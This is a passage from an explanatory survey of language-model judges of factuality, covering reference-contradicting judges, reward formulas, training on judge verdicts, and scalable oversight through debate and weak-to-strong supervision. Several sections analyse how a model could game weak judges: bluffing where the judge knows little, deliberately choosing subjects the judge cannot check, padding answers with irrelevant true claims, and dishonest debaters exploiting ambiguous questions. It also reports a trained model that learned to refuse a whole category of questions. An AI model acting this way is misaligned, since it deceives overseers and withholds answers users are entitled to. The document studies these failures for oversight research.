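| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 |

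GPT-4o mostly called an answer correct only if it agreed with both the reference and what the model had learned in training. On NQ-Open with random swaps, it rejected 92% of the true answers, as it should when they contradict the reference, but it accepted only 27% of the answers that matched the wrong reference.

Two further tests suggest that belief causes the drop. The drop nearly vanished when the experimenters chose a wrong reference that the judge believed. It was larger when they swapped in a famous person than when they swapped in an obscure one. The judges also followed the reference more often on facts that change quickly, about which they probably had weaker beliefs.

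The paper tested prompts as a remedy only on GPT-4o. The best was a plain instruction to rely solely on the reference, which cut the drop with random swaps from 37.3 to 22.5 points on NQ-Open and from 48.7 to 34.1 on SciQ. Worked examples helped little. Chain of thought usually helped with plausible swaps, but it increased the drop with random swaps on three of the four datasets, including a rise to 66.2 points on SciQ. In each of 50 cases where chain of thought had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, the judge used its own knowledge to argue against the reference.

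The paper suggests fine-tuning judges to resist the problem, using examples where the reference contradicts the judge's belief, but it did not test this. Its results support the idea indirectly. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B lost far less than the standard version, and since the two share a size and a name, the difference probably comes from their training after pretraining.

Judges can also rely on their own knowledge when the reference is correct. In *Task Matters* (2025), GPT-4o graded answers against known correct ones. It agreed with human annotators less (a kappa of 0.79) than the annotators agreed with each other (0.90). Some of its disagreements arose because it relied on its own knowledge instead of the reference answer.

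### When disbelief is useful

Whether a judge should follow the evidence depends on what the verdict is for. If the task is to check whether exam answers match a key or a summary matches its source, the judge should follow the document even when the document is wrong. It should also follow the document when the facts may have changed since the judge was trained.

A judge that doubts its reference can help a user who wants to know what is true, because references contain mistakes, as those in MT-Bench did. A judge that refused to accept "Bing Russell" as Mowgli's enemy would fail the swapped-reference test but serve most users well.

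Suppose a judge's own beliefs are right on 80% of true-or-false claims, the evidence is right on 90%, and their errors are independent. They then disagree on 26 claims in 100, and the evidence is right on 18 of those, or 69%. They agree on the other 74, and both are right on about 72 of those, or 97%. So the judge should usually follow the more reliable of the two, but someone with time to check only some claims should start with the disagreements. Agreement is a much weaker sign that both are right when the judge has learned the same mistake that the evidence contains.

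A yes-or-no verdict does not show whether a judge noticed a conflict between the record and the texts. Shah and colleagues gave judges the option to cite such a conflict as a reason. Gemini used it on 14 of the 24 outdated documents missing from the record, Gemma on three, GPT-5.5 on two and Claude on none. Gemini had therefore silently approved many documents despite a conflict it could report when asked. The option did not help the other judges much, so a developer would have to test it on the judge in use.

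### Which errors shrink as the judge knows more

Failed searches leave fewer claims unsettled when the judge knows more. In the simple model, the share of claims still unsettled with evidence is (1 − *k*)(1 − *f*). With an *f* of 0.4, that is 48% for a judge with a *k* of 0.2, and about 22% for one with a *k* of 0.64. The gain doesn't extend to claims about recent events or private documents, where *k* is close to zero for any judge.

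Knowledge might also improve the search, since a judge that has heard of Mary Kenneth Keller can look for her, but it can bias the search too. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) had Llama 3.1 write imaginary documents that supported or refuted a claim, then used those documents to search for real evidence. About half of the evidence was unique to each side. Llama sometimes refused to write supporting documents for claims it judged false, which biased the search against them. The final verdicts still changed little.

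False evidence should do less harm to a judge that already knows the correct answer, provided that the judge keeps its correct belief. Sun and colleagues found that larger models in the same family kept their correct beliefs more reliably. But Qwen3-32B, which was right most of the time on its own, still abandoned about half of its confident correct verdicts when given false evidence. In Shah and colleagues' pilot, Gemini saw only the citation, without either text or any record, and still correctly identified 11 of 24 outdated documents. It may therefore have known some of the replacements from training, but in the main test it approved nearly every outdated document that the record listed as in force.

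A judge that knows more can conflict with a reference more often, because a reference can only contradict a belief the judge already holds. In *Judging Against the Reference*, larger models in the same family were not consistently better at following the reference, and some were worse. GPT-5 presumably knows more than GPT-4o and lost almost nothing, which again suggests that training matters more than knowledge here. *Task Matters* warns that stronger models may make the problem worse, because GPT-5.2 had the steepest fall when the context contradicted its knowledge on tasks that required that knowledge. That fall seems to reflect the opposite fault, a model giving up its knowledge too easily.

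As models grow, they may go from abstaining too often to abstaining too rarely. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a study by Joren and colleagues in which small models abstained or made mistakes even with sufficient evidence, while large models answered when the evidence was insufficient. More knowledge does little to prevent the remaining errors, such as rejecting a claim over a missing detail, entering a verdict that contradicts the judge's own reasoning, or choosing one side of a real dispute. To fix those, developers have to change the instructions, the permitted verdicts or the rules for processing verdicts.

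## What happens when models are revised or trained on the judge's verdicts

When a judge is used only to measure a chatbot, an error it misses makes the chatbot's score too high. The damage is greater when developers have the chatbot revise its answers based on the verdicts or train it to earn good ones, because gaps in the judge's knowledge can then affect what the chatbot writes.

### When a guess earns more than "I don't know"

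Take an invented training reward. A claim that the judge leaves unflagged earns 1 point, a flagged claim costs *L* points, and "I don't know" earns nothing. If the judge detects a share *d* of false claims, a claim that is certain to be false earns on average

(1 − *d*) − *dL*.

With the plain prompt, GPT-4 detected 24.4% of FELM's false segments in 2023. At that detection rate and *L* = 1, a false claim would earn 0.756 − 0.244 = 0.51 points on average, more than admitting ignorance would. False claims keep this advantage until *L* reaches (1 − *d*) ÷ *d*, where *d* is the detection rate, which here is about 3.1. With the reference documents, GPT-4 detected 39.2%, which lowers the threshold to about 1.6. On FELM's science questions, it detected 11.8% without documents, which gives a threshold of about 7.5.

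The table adds the reward for a true claim, which depends on the judge's false-alarm rate.

| Judge | Average reward for a false claim, *L* = 1 | Average reward for a true claim, *L* = 1 | *L* above which a false claim loses points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain (2023) | 0.51 | 0.94 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4, document (2023) | 0.22 | 0.90 | 1.6 |
| Vicuna-33B, plain (2023) | −0.47 | −0.44 | 0.4 |
| GPT-6 Sol, contradictions (2026) | −0.58 | 0.68 | 0.3 |

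Vicuna-33B flagged most segments whether or not they were false, so a model trained on its verdicts would get the most reward by saying nothing. Training on GPT-6 Sol's verdicts would penalize bluffing even at *L* = 1. But GPT-6 Sol's rates were measured on whole responses, most of them with artificial errors, and it would probably do worse on the mistakes a chatbot makes on its own.

A chatbot is usually unsure of a claim rather than certain that it is false. A model that is 50% sure breaks even at *L* = 1 with a perfect judge, but with GPT-4's plain-prompt rates it breaks even only when *L* is about 6.3.

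A large penalty also works only if the judge misses false claims at random, which it does not. In the simple model, GPT-4 flagged only about 4% of the claims whose facts it did not know. Making a false claim of that sort still raises the chatbot's expected reward until *L* reaches about 24, and at that level each false alarm on a true claim brings a very large penalty. A chatbot could in principle learn which subjects the judge knows little about and bluff on those.

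Many benchmarks in effect set *L* to zero. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that under right-or-wrong grading, "I don't know" gets zero, the same as a confident mistake, so the best strategy is never to abstain.

### Revising answers on a judge's feedback

Kumar and colleagues tested what happens when a chatbot acts on a judge's reports. They ran the judge with and without the source material, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. Seeing the source raised the balanced accuracy of three judges by about 20 points on LLM-AggreFact, whose labels record whether a claim agrees with a document. For one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, it also cut false alarms from 43% to 15%.

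In the revision test, Llama-3.1-8B answered 300 HaluEval questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash reported any errors, and Llama revised its answers. A program then compared the new answers with the known correct ones. Without the source, the judge still saw the question and the answer, so it was working closed-book. Kumar and colleagues ran the same loop on arithmetic problems and on instructions with checkable requirements, such as a length limit. In those tests, the judge without the source did not see the problem or the instruction, so the results are weaker evidence about fact-checking.

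| After one round of revision | Factual questions | Arithmetic | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 77% | 88% | 84% |
| Judge without the source | 73% | 85% | 70% |
| Judge with the source | 78% | 86% | 88% |
| No report, only "revise" | 74% | 69% | 87% |
| Errors reported by a program | 81% | 91% | 90% |

Revising the factual answers using the closed-book judge's reports made them 3.7 points worse (95% interval −7.0 to −0.7). But an instruction to revise without a report made them 3.0 points worse, so most of the loss may come from asking a model to reconsider answers that were already right. Kumar and colleagues had predicted that answers revised using the closed-book judge's reports would end at least 5 points below those revised without a report, but they did not.

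False alarms matter a great deal here because most of the answers were right before revision. In a separate test on HaluEval's own answers, the same closed-book judge flagged 54% of the correct ones and, going by its balanced accuracy, about 83% of the wrong ones. At those rates, if 77% of 300 answers were right, the judge would flag about 125 right answers and 57 wrong ones. Revision would then improve accuracy only if flagging a wrong answer led to a correction more than twice as often as flagging a right answer led to an error. A chatbot that made a mistake because it lacked the fact can seldom correct it.

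The judge did better when it wasn't shown the question, flagging only 20% of the correct answers. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question led the judge to think of its own answer and grade against it. They can't isolate the cause, because the two prompts also differed in wording.

The source appeared more valuable when the experiment was repeated with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. The factual answers got 7.3 points worse without the source and 15.7 points better with it. Two further runs gave nearly the same results. The gain with the source was larger than the 4.7-point gain from the program, which reported only that an answer was wrong, not why.

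In the instruction test, the share of requirements met fell in each of three rounds of feedback from the judge that had not seen the instructions, from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%. In the one-round test, the model fixed about as many failures with the judge's report as without it (90 against 98), but it broke far more requirements that it had been meeting (331 against 56).

The study has several weaknesses. Kumar and colleagues all work at a company, Hosho, and they kept their predictions in a private repository, so outsiders cannot yet check when they wrote them. Most of the predictions did not meet the threshold they had set, though 50 of the 81 they tested went in the expected direction. The Claude replication came after the planned experiments. A single 8-billion-parameter model wrote and revised all the factual answers, and a stronger model might ignore more of the bad advice.

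### Rewards from the model's own confidence

When a model is trained on verdicts, a verdict on one answer can affect many others. A developer samples several responses to a prompt, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The scores can be closed-book, such as the model's own confidence, or come from checking the responses against retrieved documents. Either way, the trained model answers without the checker.

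*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared a retrieval score with a confidence score on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2. GPT-3.5 split each response into atomic claims. For the retrieval score, a small model checked the claims against Wikipedia, as in *FActScore*. For the confidence score, GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, Llama 1 answered it 20 times, and the score was the share of answers in the largest group that agreed. For instance, "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and the claim scores 0.9 if 18 of the 20 answers agree with each other.

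They then trained the models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better-scoring response in each pair more likely. The table gives the share of facts that were wrong and the average number of correct facts per response. For medical answers, irrelevant facts also count against the model.

| Model and task | No factuality training | Trained on confidence | Trained on Wikipedia checks |
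|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, biographies | 43.2% wrong, 13.8 correct | 21.7% wrong, 10.6 correct | 18.8% wrong, 14.8 correct |
| Llama 2, biographies | 29.9% wrong, 12.2 correct | 15.4% wrong, 11.3 correct | 10.5% wrong, 17.1 correct |
| Llama 1, medical questions | 37.0% wrong, 10.8 correct | 35.8% wrong, 12.3 correct | 29.3% wrong, 10.9 correct |
| Llama 2, medical questions | 36.5% wrong, 11.8 correct | 29.6% wrong, 11.4 correct | 21.7% wrong, 12.5 correct |

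A reward with no outside evidence halved the error rate on biographies. This fits the finding that models have information about their own uncertainty that their answers don't reflect. When a model invents a date, it tends to invent a different one each time, which the agreement score detects. The score would miss a false belief that the model repeats consistently. Wikipedia checks did better in all four comparisons. For biographies, they also led the models to state more correct facts, while the confidence reward led them to state fewer.

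The comparison somewhat favours the models trained on Wikipedia checks, because the same kind of check provided both the reward and the test. But human raters confirmed the gain for Llama 1, putting its accuracy on biographies at 58.2% before training on Wikipedia checks and 84.6% after. Tian and colleagues don't report a human check of the models trained on confidence.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward that needs no search during training because developers prepare it in advance from verified facts stated by the base model. *Features as Rewards* (2026) proposes a reward based on probes of the model's internal activations, much like the probes in *Inside-Out*. Such a reward takes little compute, but it tracks the model's internal estimate of whether a claim is true, so a confident mistake would still earn a high score.

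### Rewards from search

Most recent studies use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model keeps generating new responses during training and learns from their scores. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) compared three rewards on Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-32B checked the responses for the two rewards that use retrieved web pages.

- **General judge.** A language model without documents rates the overall quality of the response from 0 to 10.
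- **VeriScore.** A pipeline splits the response into claims, and the reward depends on how many of them the retrieved text supports.
- **All-or-nothing check.** The response earns 1 if the checker finds no contradiction with the retrieved text and 0 if it finds any.

| Reward | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | Win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
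| General judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| All-or-nothing check | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

AlpacaEval uses another language model to compare the overall quality of responses. Training on the ratings of the judge without documents made long answers less accurate, while training on either retrieval reward made them far more accurate. The judge's ignorance may not explain the drop, because this judge was asked to rate quality rather than truth. When the researchers corrected a factual error in one sample response, its rating rose by only 0.1. The experiment does not show how a closed-book judge would have done if it had been told to look only for false claims.

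Training with the all-or-nothing check taught the model when to withhold claims, but no new facts. The average number of claims in a biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model had dropped about 16 of its 21 false claims. On PopQA's short questions, it declined to answer 55% of the time, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22% to 40%. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, against 20.2% before training.

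This reward avoids the bluffing problem. A response that admits uncertainty earns 1, the same as a correct response or one whose false claim goes undetected. Bluffing therefore never earns more than "I don't know", and it earns less on average if the checker detects any false claims, so even a poor checker would discourage it. The drawback is that the reward doesn't encourage the model to answer at all. Only a separate penalty for drifting away from the original model does that, and when Chen, Asai and colleagues made the penalty too weak, the model learned to give short, uninformative answers.

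In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B with a reward for claims that Google Search results support. Averaged over six sets of prompts, the share of unsupported claims fell from 55.0% to 31.9%, and the number of supported claims per response rose from 23.5 to 29.0. They did not have people check the results, and their automatic test was a version of the tool that computed the reward, but with different models.

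They also found that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained to reason, made more unsupported claims than comparable models without that training, by 10 and 13 points. They suggest that RL on mathematics and code had neglected facts, but did not test this.

### True but useless claims

Giving the judge evidence makes it harder for a model to earn reward with false claims, but the model can still earn reward with true claims that nobody asked for. In an early experiment by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, the model had to say who Leon Wildes is. It answered that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

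Their final reward was

*F* ÷ (*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ · [better than the original model's answer],

where *F* is the number of supported claims and *T* the total. The last bracket is 1 if a language model prefers the new answer and 0 otherwise, and λ and μ set the weights.

| Parts of the reward | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported | Win rate against the original model |
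|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 23.5 | 22.1 | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 30.0 | 10.1 | 69.7% | 43.5% |
| Precision and number of claims | 38.3 | 10.5 | 74.5% | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference | 29.0 | 10.8 | 68.1% | 54.4% |

The second reward produced the model with the highest measured accuracy, but that model was also the least useful because it padded its answers with general statements. Preferences from Llama-3.1-8B, working without search, fixed this. Apparently, a closed-book judge that would be unreliable on facts can still tell whether a response answers the question.

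Adding a relevance term to the reward may not fully stop models from making true but irrelevant claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), a reproducibility study, found such claims in about two fifths of the responses from every method that produces long ones. In one of those methods, FactGRPO, the reward rose with the number of such claims even though it included a term for relevance.

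Another remedy is to subtract a fixed penalty for each claim. In *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), a response's reward is the sum of (*z* − ε) over its claims, where *z* is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for a wrong one, and ε is the penalty. Adding a claim then raises the expected reward only if its chance of being marked correct is above ε. GPT-4 with the plain prompt accepted 75.6% of FELM's false segments and about 97% of the correct ones. With a checker that weak, ε would have to be above 0.756 to discourage claims that are certain to be false. Even then, a claim that the model is 50% sure of would pass about 86% of the time, so including it could still raise the expected reward.

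### What a trained model keeps from its judge

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) tested whether a more knowledgeable judge produces a more truthful model, as the findings above suggest. In 814 RL runs, Yue and Vance trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer closed-book questions or abstain. The judge's knowledge of individual answers mattered little, correcting only about one answer in every hundred questions. If the judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model learned to repeat that answer, but only on the same question. Models trained on the answer key or with a much stronger judge were no better at deciding which new questions to attempt. The untrained model did at least as well by sampling 32 answers and abstaining if they disagreed.

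This agrees with the PopQA result, where training improved the model's choice of when to answer but added no facts. It also makes the bluffing calculation less worrying, because a judge's scattered misses may teach a model only a few wrong answers, without teaching it to bluff on new questions. The calculation still applies to the questions used in training, and a low penalty could make the model guess more often in general.

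A judge's mistakes about a whole category did carry over to the model trained on its verdicts. One judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, and the trained model then refused to answer 98% of new questions of that kind. The harm came from false alarms, which do more damage when the reward is designed to stop bluffing. Overall accuracy and abstention rates did not reveal the loss, so a developer would have to compare refusals by category to find it.

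Yue and Vance also tried a reward with no judge and no labels, which rewarded the model for giving the most common answer among its own samples from before training. This did as well as training on the answer key and did not lose the category. The method resembles Tian and colleagues' confidence score, but in 2023 that score did worse than checks against Wikipedia on biographies and medical questions. The tasks may explain the difference. On a short question, the model only has to get one answer right or withhold it. In a biography, it also chooses which facts to include, and a check against a document can reward it for including more of the facts it knows.

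## Can a weaker model supervise one that knows more?

In some of these training experiments, the judge was larger than the model it trained. For example, Qwen3-32B checked the responses of Qwen3-8B. A laboratory training its strongest model has no stronger judge available, and its human raters may know less than the model about many subjects. Researchers call methods for supervising a model under these conditions **scalable oversight**.

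### The argument from the judge's smaller knowledge

Suppose a model knows every fact its judge knows, plus others, and always states what it believes. It can then be wrong only about facts it doesn't know. The judge doesn't know those facts either, so it has no knowledge that would reveal any of the model's errors.

In the simple model, the judge's detection rate exceeds its false-alarm rate by (1 − *g*)*k*₁ + *g* *k*₂, where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the shares of false and true claims whose facts it knows. Here *k*₁ is zero, so the gap is *g* *k*₂. If the judge approves whatever it doesn't know, *g* is near zero and its balanced accuracy is close to 50%.

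A judge that rejects whatever it doesn't know does better, because it can accept the true claims it recognises. Say a model makes 100 claims, 80 of them true, and the judge knows the facts behind 60 of those 80. If it flags the other 40 claims, it catches all 20 false ones but also flags 20 true ones. It flags them only because it doesn't know them, so it can't tell which half is false. If the model improves to 95 true claims and the judge still recognises only 60 of them, it flags 35 true claims and 5 false ones, so seven flags in eight are false alarms.

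### How far the premises hold

Calderon and colleagues found that a model can get a fact wrong even though it has stored it. A judge that knows less overall can catch such a mistake if it recalls the fact, and it can catch faulty arithmetic by redoing the calculation. It is less clear whether a model can catch such mistakes in its own answers. In 2023, ChatGPT did no better than chance at judging its own errors on the FELM benchmark, and Krumdick and colleagues found that judges approved their own wrong responses more often than those of other models.

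Smaller models also know some things that larger ones don't. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained small models (1 to 3 billion parameters) and larger ones (7 to 9 billion) on 15 language tasks. When both had learned from correct answers, the small models got 79.2% of the test items right and the larger ones 86.3%. At least one of the two was right on 89.2%. By these figures, the small models were right on roughly a fifth of the items that the larger ones missed (2.9% out of 13.7%).

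If each task is a choice between two answers, a small model could judge a larger one by rejecting every answer that differs from its own. It would catch about 21% of the larger model's errors and wrongly reject about 12% of its correct answers, for a balanced accuracy of 55%. The small model would therefore be a poor judge, even though it knows some things the larger one doesn't. The tasks are of several kinds, so this accuracy may differ for pure recall.

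The least secure premise is that a model states what it believes. A reward that favours bluffing can teach a model to assert claims it doubts. This can help the judge, which may know the facts that the model is misstating. But a model that misleads on purpose could also choose subjects the judge doesn't know, where its errors are hardest to detect. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) suggests that lying makes a model somewhat less persuasive. Its experiments used subjective questions, though, where nobody could look up the answer.

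### What a weaker judge's scores are worth

Even a judge that misses many errors might help measure a model if people check some of its verdicts and correct for its bias. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, worked out how many human labels this can save.

For each answer, let *s* be 1 if the human label is "correct" and 0 if it is "wrong", and let *s̃* be the judge's verdict on the same scale. The goal is to estimate *b*, the share of the model's answers that are correct. Averaging the judge's verdicts gives a biased estimate, since missed errors push it up and false alarms push it down. The usual correction, prediction-powered inference, takes a small set of *n* answers with human labels and a large set with verdicts only:

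estimate of *b* = average of *s̃* on the large set + average of (*s* − *s̃*) on the small set.

The second term measures the judge's bias and removes it. A refined version gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative, so that the estimate is never noisier than one from the human labels alone. If verdicts cost nothing and are unlimited in number, *n* human labels become worth

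*n* ÷ (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the human labels. Dorner and colleagues proved that no other unbiased method does better, as long as it uses only the scores and not the content of the questions.

Their main theorem concerns a judge that is no more accurate than the model. Let AG be the share of answers on which the judge agrees with the human label. If 0.5 ≤ AG ≤ *b*, then ρ² ≤ 0.5. The judge can therefore reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

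A judge weaker than the model it supervises makes at least as many mistakes as the model does. If the model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge gives 10 wrong verdicts, the outcome depends on whether the judge accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones.

| The judge's 10 mistakes | Wrong answers caught (of 10) | Correct answers flagged (of 90) | ρ² | What 200 human labels become worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
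| All missed errors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Five of each kind | 5 | 5 | 0.20 | 249 |
| All false alarms | 10 | 10 | 0.44 | 360 |

The last judge resembles one that rejects whatever it doesn't know. It catches every error, but half the answers it flags are correct. As wrong answers become rarer, the ρ² of such a judge rises towards 0.5 but stays below it.

The limit of 2 assumes that researchers choose the answers to label at random, that the human labels are correct, and that the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for the correction method above when the judge gives a graded score. The most important assumption is that judging is about as hard as answering. If the judge makes only a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to 2 ÷ ε, so a judge that makes half as many mistakes could quadruple the value of the labels.

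Dorner and colleagues had GPT-4, Claude Sonnet or Llama 3 70B mark models' answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. The judges' marks never made one human label worth as much as two, except when the judges marked Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. The gain was often far smaller. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 compared chatbots' responses, the gain came close to a factor of two in some cases. Letting Llama 3.1 405B give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised the gain for every model it marked, but the gain stayed below a factor of two for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

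By the same formula, GPT-4's verdicts on FELM with the plain prompt would have saved only about a tenth of the human labels, even though GPT-4 made slightly fewer mistakes as a judge than ChatGPT had made as a writer.

Without any human labels, a weak judge can even reverse a ranking of models. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and every model is right wherever the judge is right and on some other questions too. The judge marks those extra correct answers wrong, so the best model ranks last. Real models don't fit this pattern exactly, but Llama 3 70B, acting as the judge, badly scrambled the ranking of the ten best models on MMLU in mid-2024, though it was 79% accurate on the test itself.

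The correction fixes only the average. Each verdict is still as unreliable as before, so the correction doesn't help a developer who wants to highlight errors or reward individual answers.

### Debates in which the judge can check quotations

Another approach is to have strong models help the judge. In **debate**, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks one. The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than defending it. In **consultancy**, one strong model, the consultant, argues for one answer while the judge asks it questions. Researchers usually run consultancy once for the right answer and once for the wrong one, so a judge that always believes the consultant scores 50%.

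Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested both on difficult questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge couldn't. A program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story word for word, and the researchers told the judge to trust only verified quotations.

GPT-4-Turbo, as the judge, chose the correct one of two answers 48% of the time on its own, 54% after consultancy and 76% after debate. Human judges scored 60%, 78% and 88% respectively. GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5% when it could read the story itself. People were also better at recognizing when they were unsure. With their less confident verdicts excluded, about a third of the total, they were right 94% of the time, while the language models were consistently overconfident.

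Khan and colleagues also had the strong models write several arguments and use the most persuasive one. This raised the judge's accuracy in debate. In consultancy, where a model argues without an opponent, it lowered the judge's accuracy and helped consultants who argued for the wrong answer more than those who argued for the right one.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the quotations. Accuracy fell when the debaters could only argue, and it was higher when they could only quote than when they could do both. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a story in which its answer is right, and that the knowledge stored in a stronger model's parameters may be hard to cite or verify.

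### Debates about facts the judge cannot look up

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared tasks that had a source article with tasks that didn't. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judge was Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 or Gemini 1.5 Pro. On three tasks, the debaters could quote an article that the judge couldn't see. The other five, called "closed" tasks, covered knowledge, mathematics and logic.

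With an article to quote, debate beat both consultancy and the judge's own guess, except for Gemma 7B, which gained nothing over guessing. Every judge did best when it read the article itself. On the closed tasks, debate still beat consultancy but added little to what the judges could do alone:

- Gemma 7B did worse with debate than without.
- GPT-3.5 did better with debate (*p* = 0.037).
- Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference (*p* = 0.1).
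- Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, did worse.

Kenton and colleagues also let the strong model choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how a chatbot behaves. It chose correctly on 84% of the closed questions. In consultancy, the judge was equally convinced by right and wrong choices. A judge that always agreed with the model would score 84% and detect no errors. When an opponent argued for the other answer, judges noticed wrong choices far more often, but they also rejected more right ones.

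Debates also failed for reasons other than missing facts. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about TruthfulQA questions that the strongest judge had got wrong, and found only one that was impossible to settle without outside information. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had used an interpretation that favored its side. On a logic task, 11 of 12 failures came from the judge's faulty reasoning, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw.

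Later evidence is also mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) covers code and logic tasks that a program can check. Debate beat consultancy for three of five model pairings. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge verified the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the other two pairings, judges verified much less after a critique. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and rebuttals added no measurable improvement.

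Carro, Mester and colleagues (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026) chose ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, with no source to quote. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the subject. The table shows their results beside those of Khan and colleagues, with an arrow between accuracy before and after the discussion. Different people took part in the debates and the consultancies.

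| Judge | Evidence the judge could check | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Verified quotations | 48% → 54% | 48% → 76% |
| People (Khan and colleagues) | Verified quotations | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| People (Carro and colleagues) | None | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 (Carro and colleagues) | None | – | 84.8% → 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Carro and colleagues) | None | – | 85.3% → 78.9% |

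Debate improved on the prior beliefs of people without a source, but left them not far above chance. The percentages suggest groups of about 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy, so the nine-point gap in final accuracy is little larger than its standard error of about eight points. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 already knew most of the answers, so their results show how debate affects a fairly well-informed judge but are weak evidence about an ignorant one.

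*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) covers contested factual claims on which people hold strong opinions. Language models that took on a persona judged the claims correctly 78.5% of the time with debate, compared with 70.1% for people. Here too, the models may have known more than the people.

The clearest support for the argument from smaller knowledge comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), in which language models tried to persuade people of true or false answers. True and false answers were equally persuasive to people with low confidence in their own answer. False answers were less persuasive than true ones only when the person was already confident in the correct answer. That was rare, because people gave only 21% of their first answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong.

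### Training a stronger model on a weaker model's labels

To study **weak-to-strong generalisation**, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, researchers train a large model on a smaller model's labels and test whether it outperforms the smaller model. Goel, Strüber and colleagues repeated this with 12 pairs of open models on the 15 tasks mentioned earlier.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
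| Larger model before training | 75.1% |
| Smaller model, the supervisor | 79.2% |
| Larger model trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Larger model trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Either the supervisor or the larger model trained on correct labels is right | 89.2% |

The student beat its supervisor by 3.3 points, a little under half the gain it would have made if trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues attribute such gains to elicitation, in which the student learns from the labels what the task is and then uses what it already knows. Consistent with this, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right in 72% of the cases that the supervisor got wrong and a student trained on correct labels got right.

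Goel, Strüber and colleagues found a second source of gains, which is that the student learns some of what the supervisor knows. On examples that the supervisor got right but a student trained on correct labels got wrong, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 42% of the time. The gains were also larger when the supervisor and student made different mistakes. The correlation between their similarity and the gain was −0.85, though it shrank to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in their accuracy.

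For factual claims, elicitation is probably the more useful of the two. Sorting reviews by sentiment involves patterns that carry over from one item to the next. Isolated facts mostly don't carry over, so a correct label on a claim about Mary Kenneth Keller doesn't help a model learn who played the harmonica on *The Rockford Files*. A habit can carry over, such as withholding an answer when unsure. This fits the results of Yue and Vance, in which a judge's mistakes carried over to new questions only when they affected a whole category. A weak supervisor might therefore teach a stronger model to report what it believes, but it can't correct false beliefs that both models share.

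### Shared errors and panels of judges

The argument from smaller knowledge assumes that the judge's gaps include all of the model's. In practice the overlap varies, and Goel, Strüber and colleagues measured it for multiple-choice questions. Like Cohen's kappa, their measure corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κₚ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option, given the probabilities they assign to each option. Chance agreement is how often two models as accurate as these would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. A κₚ of 0 means the mistakes are unrelated, and a higher value means the models tend to choose the same wrong options.

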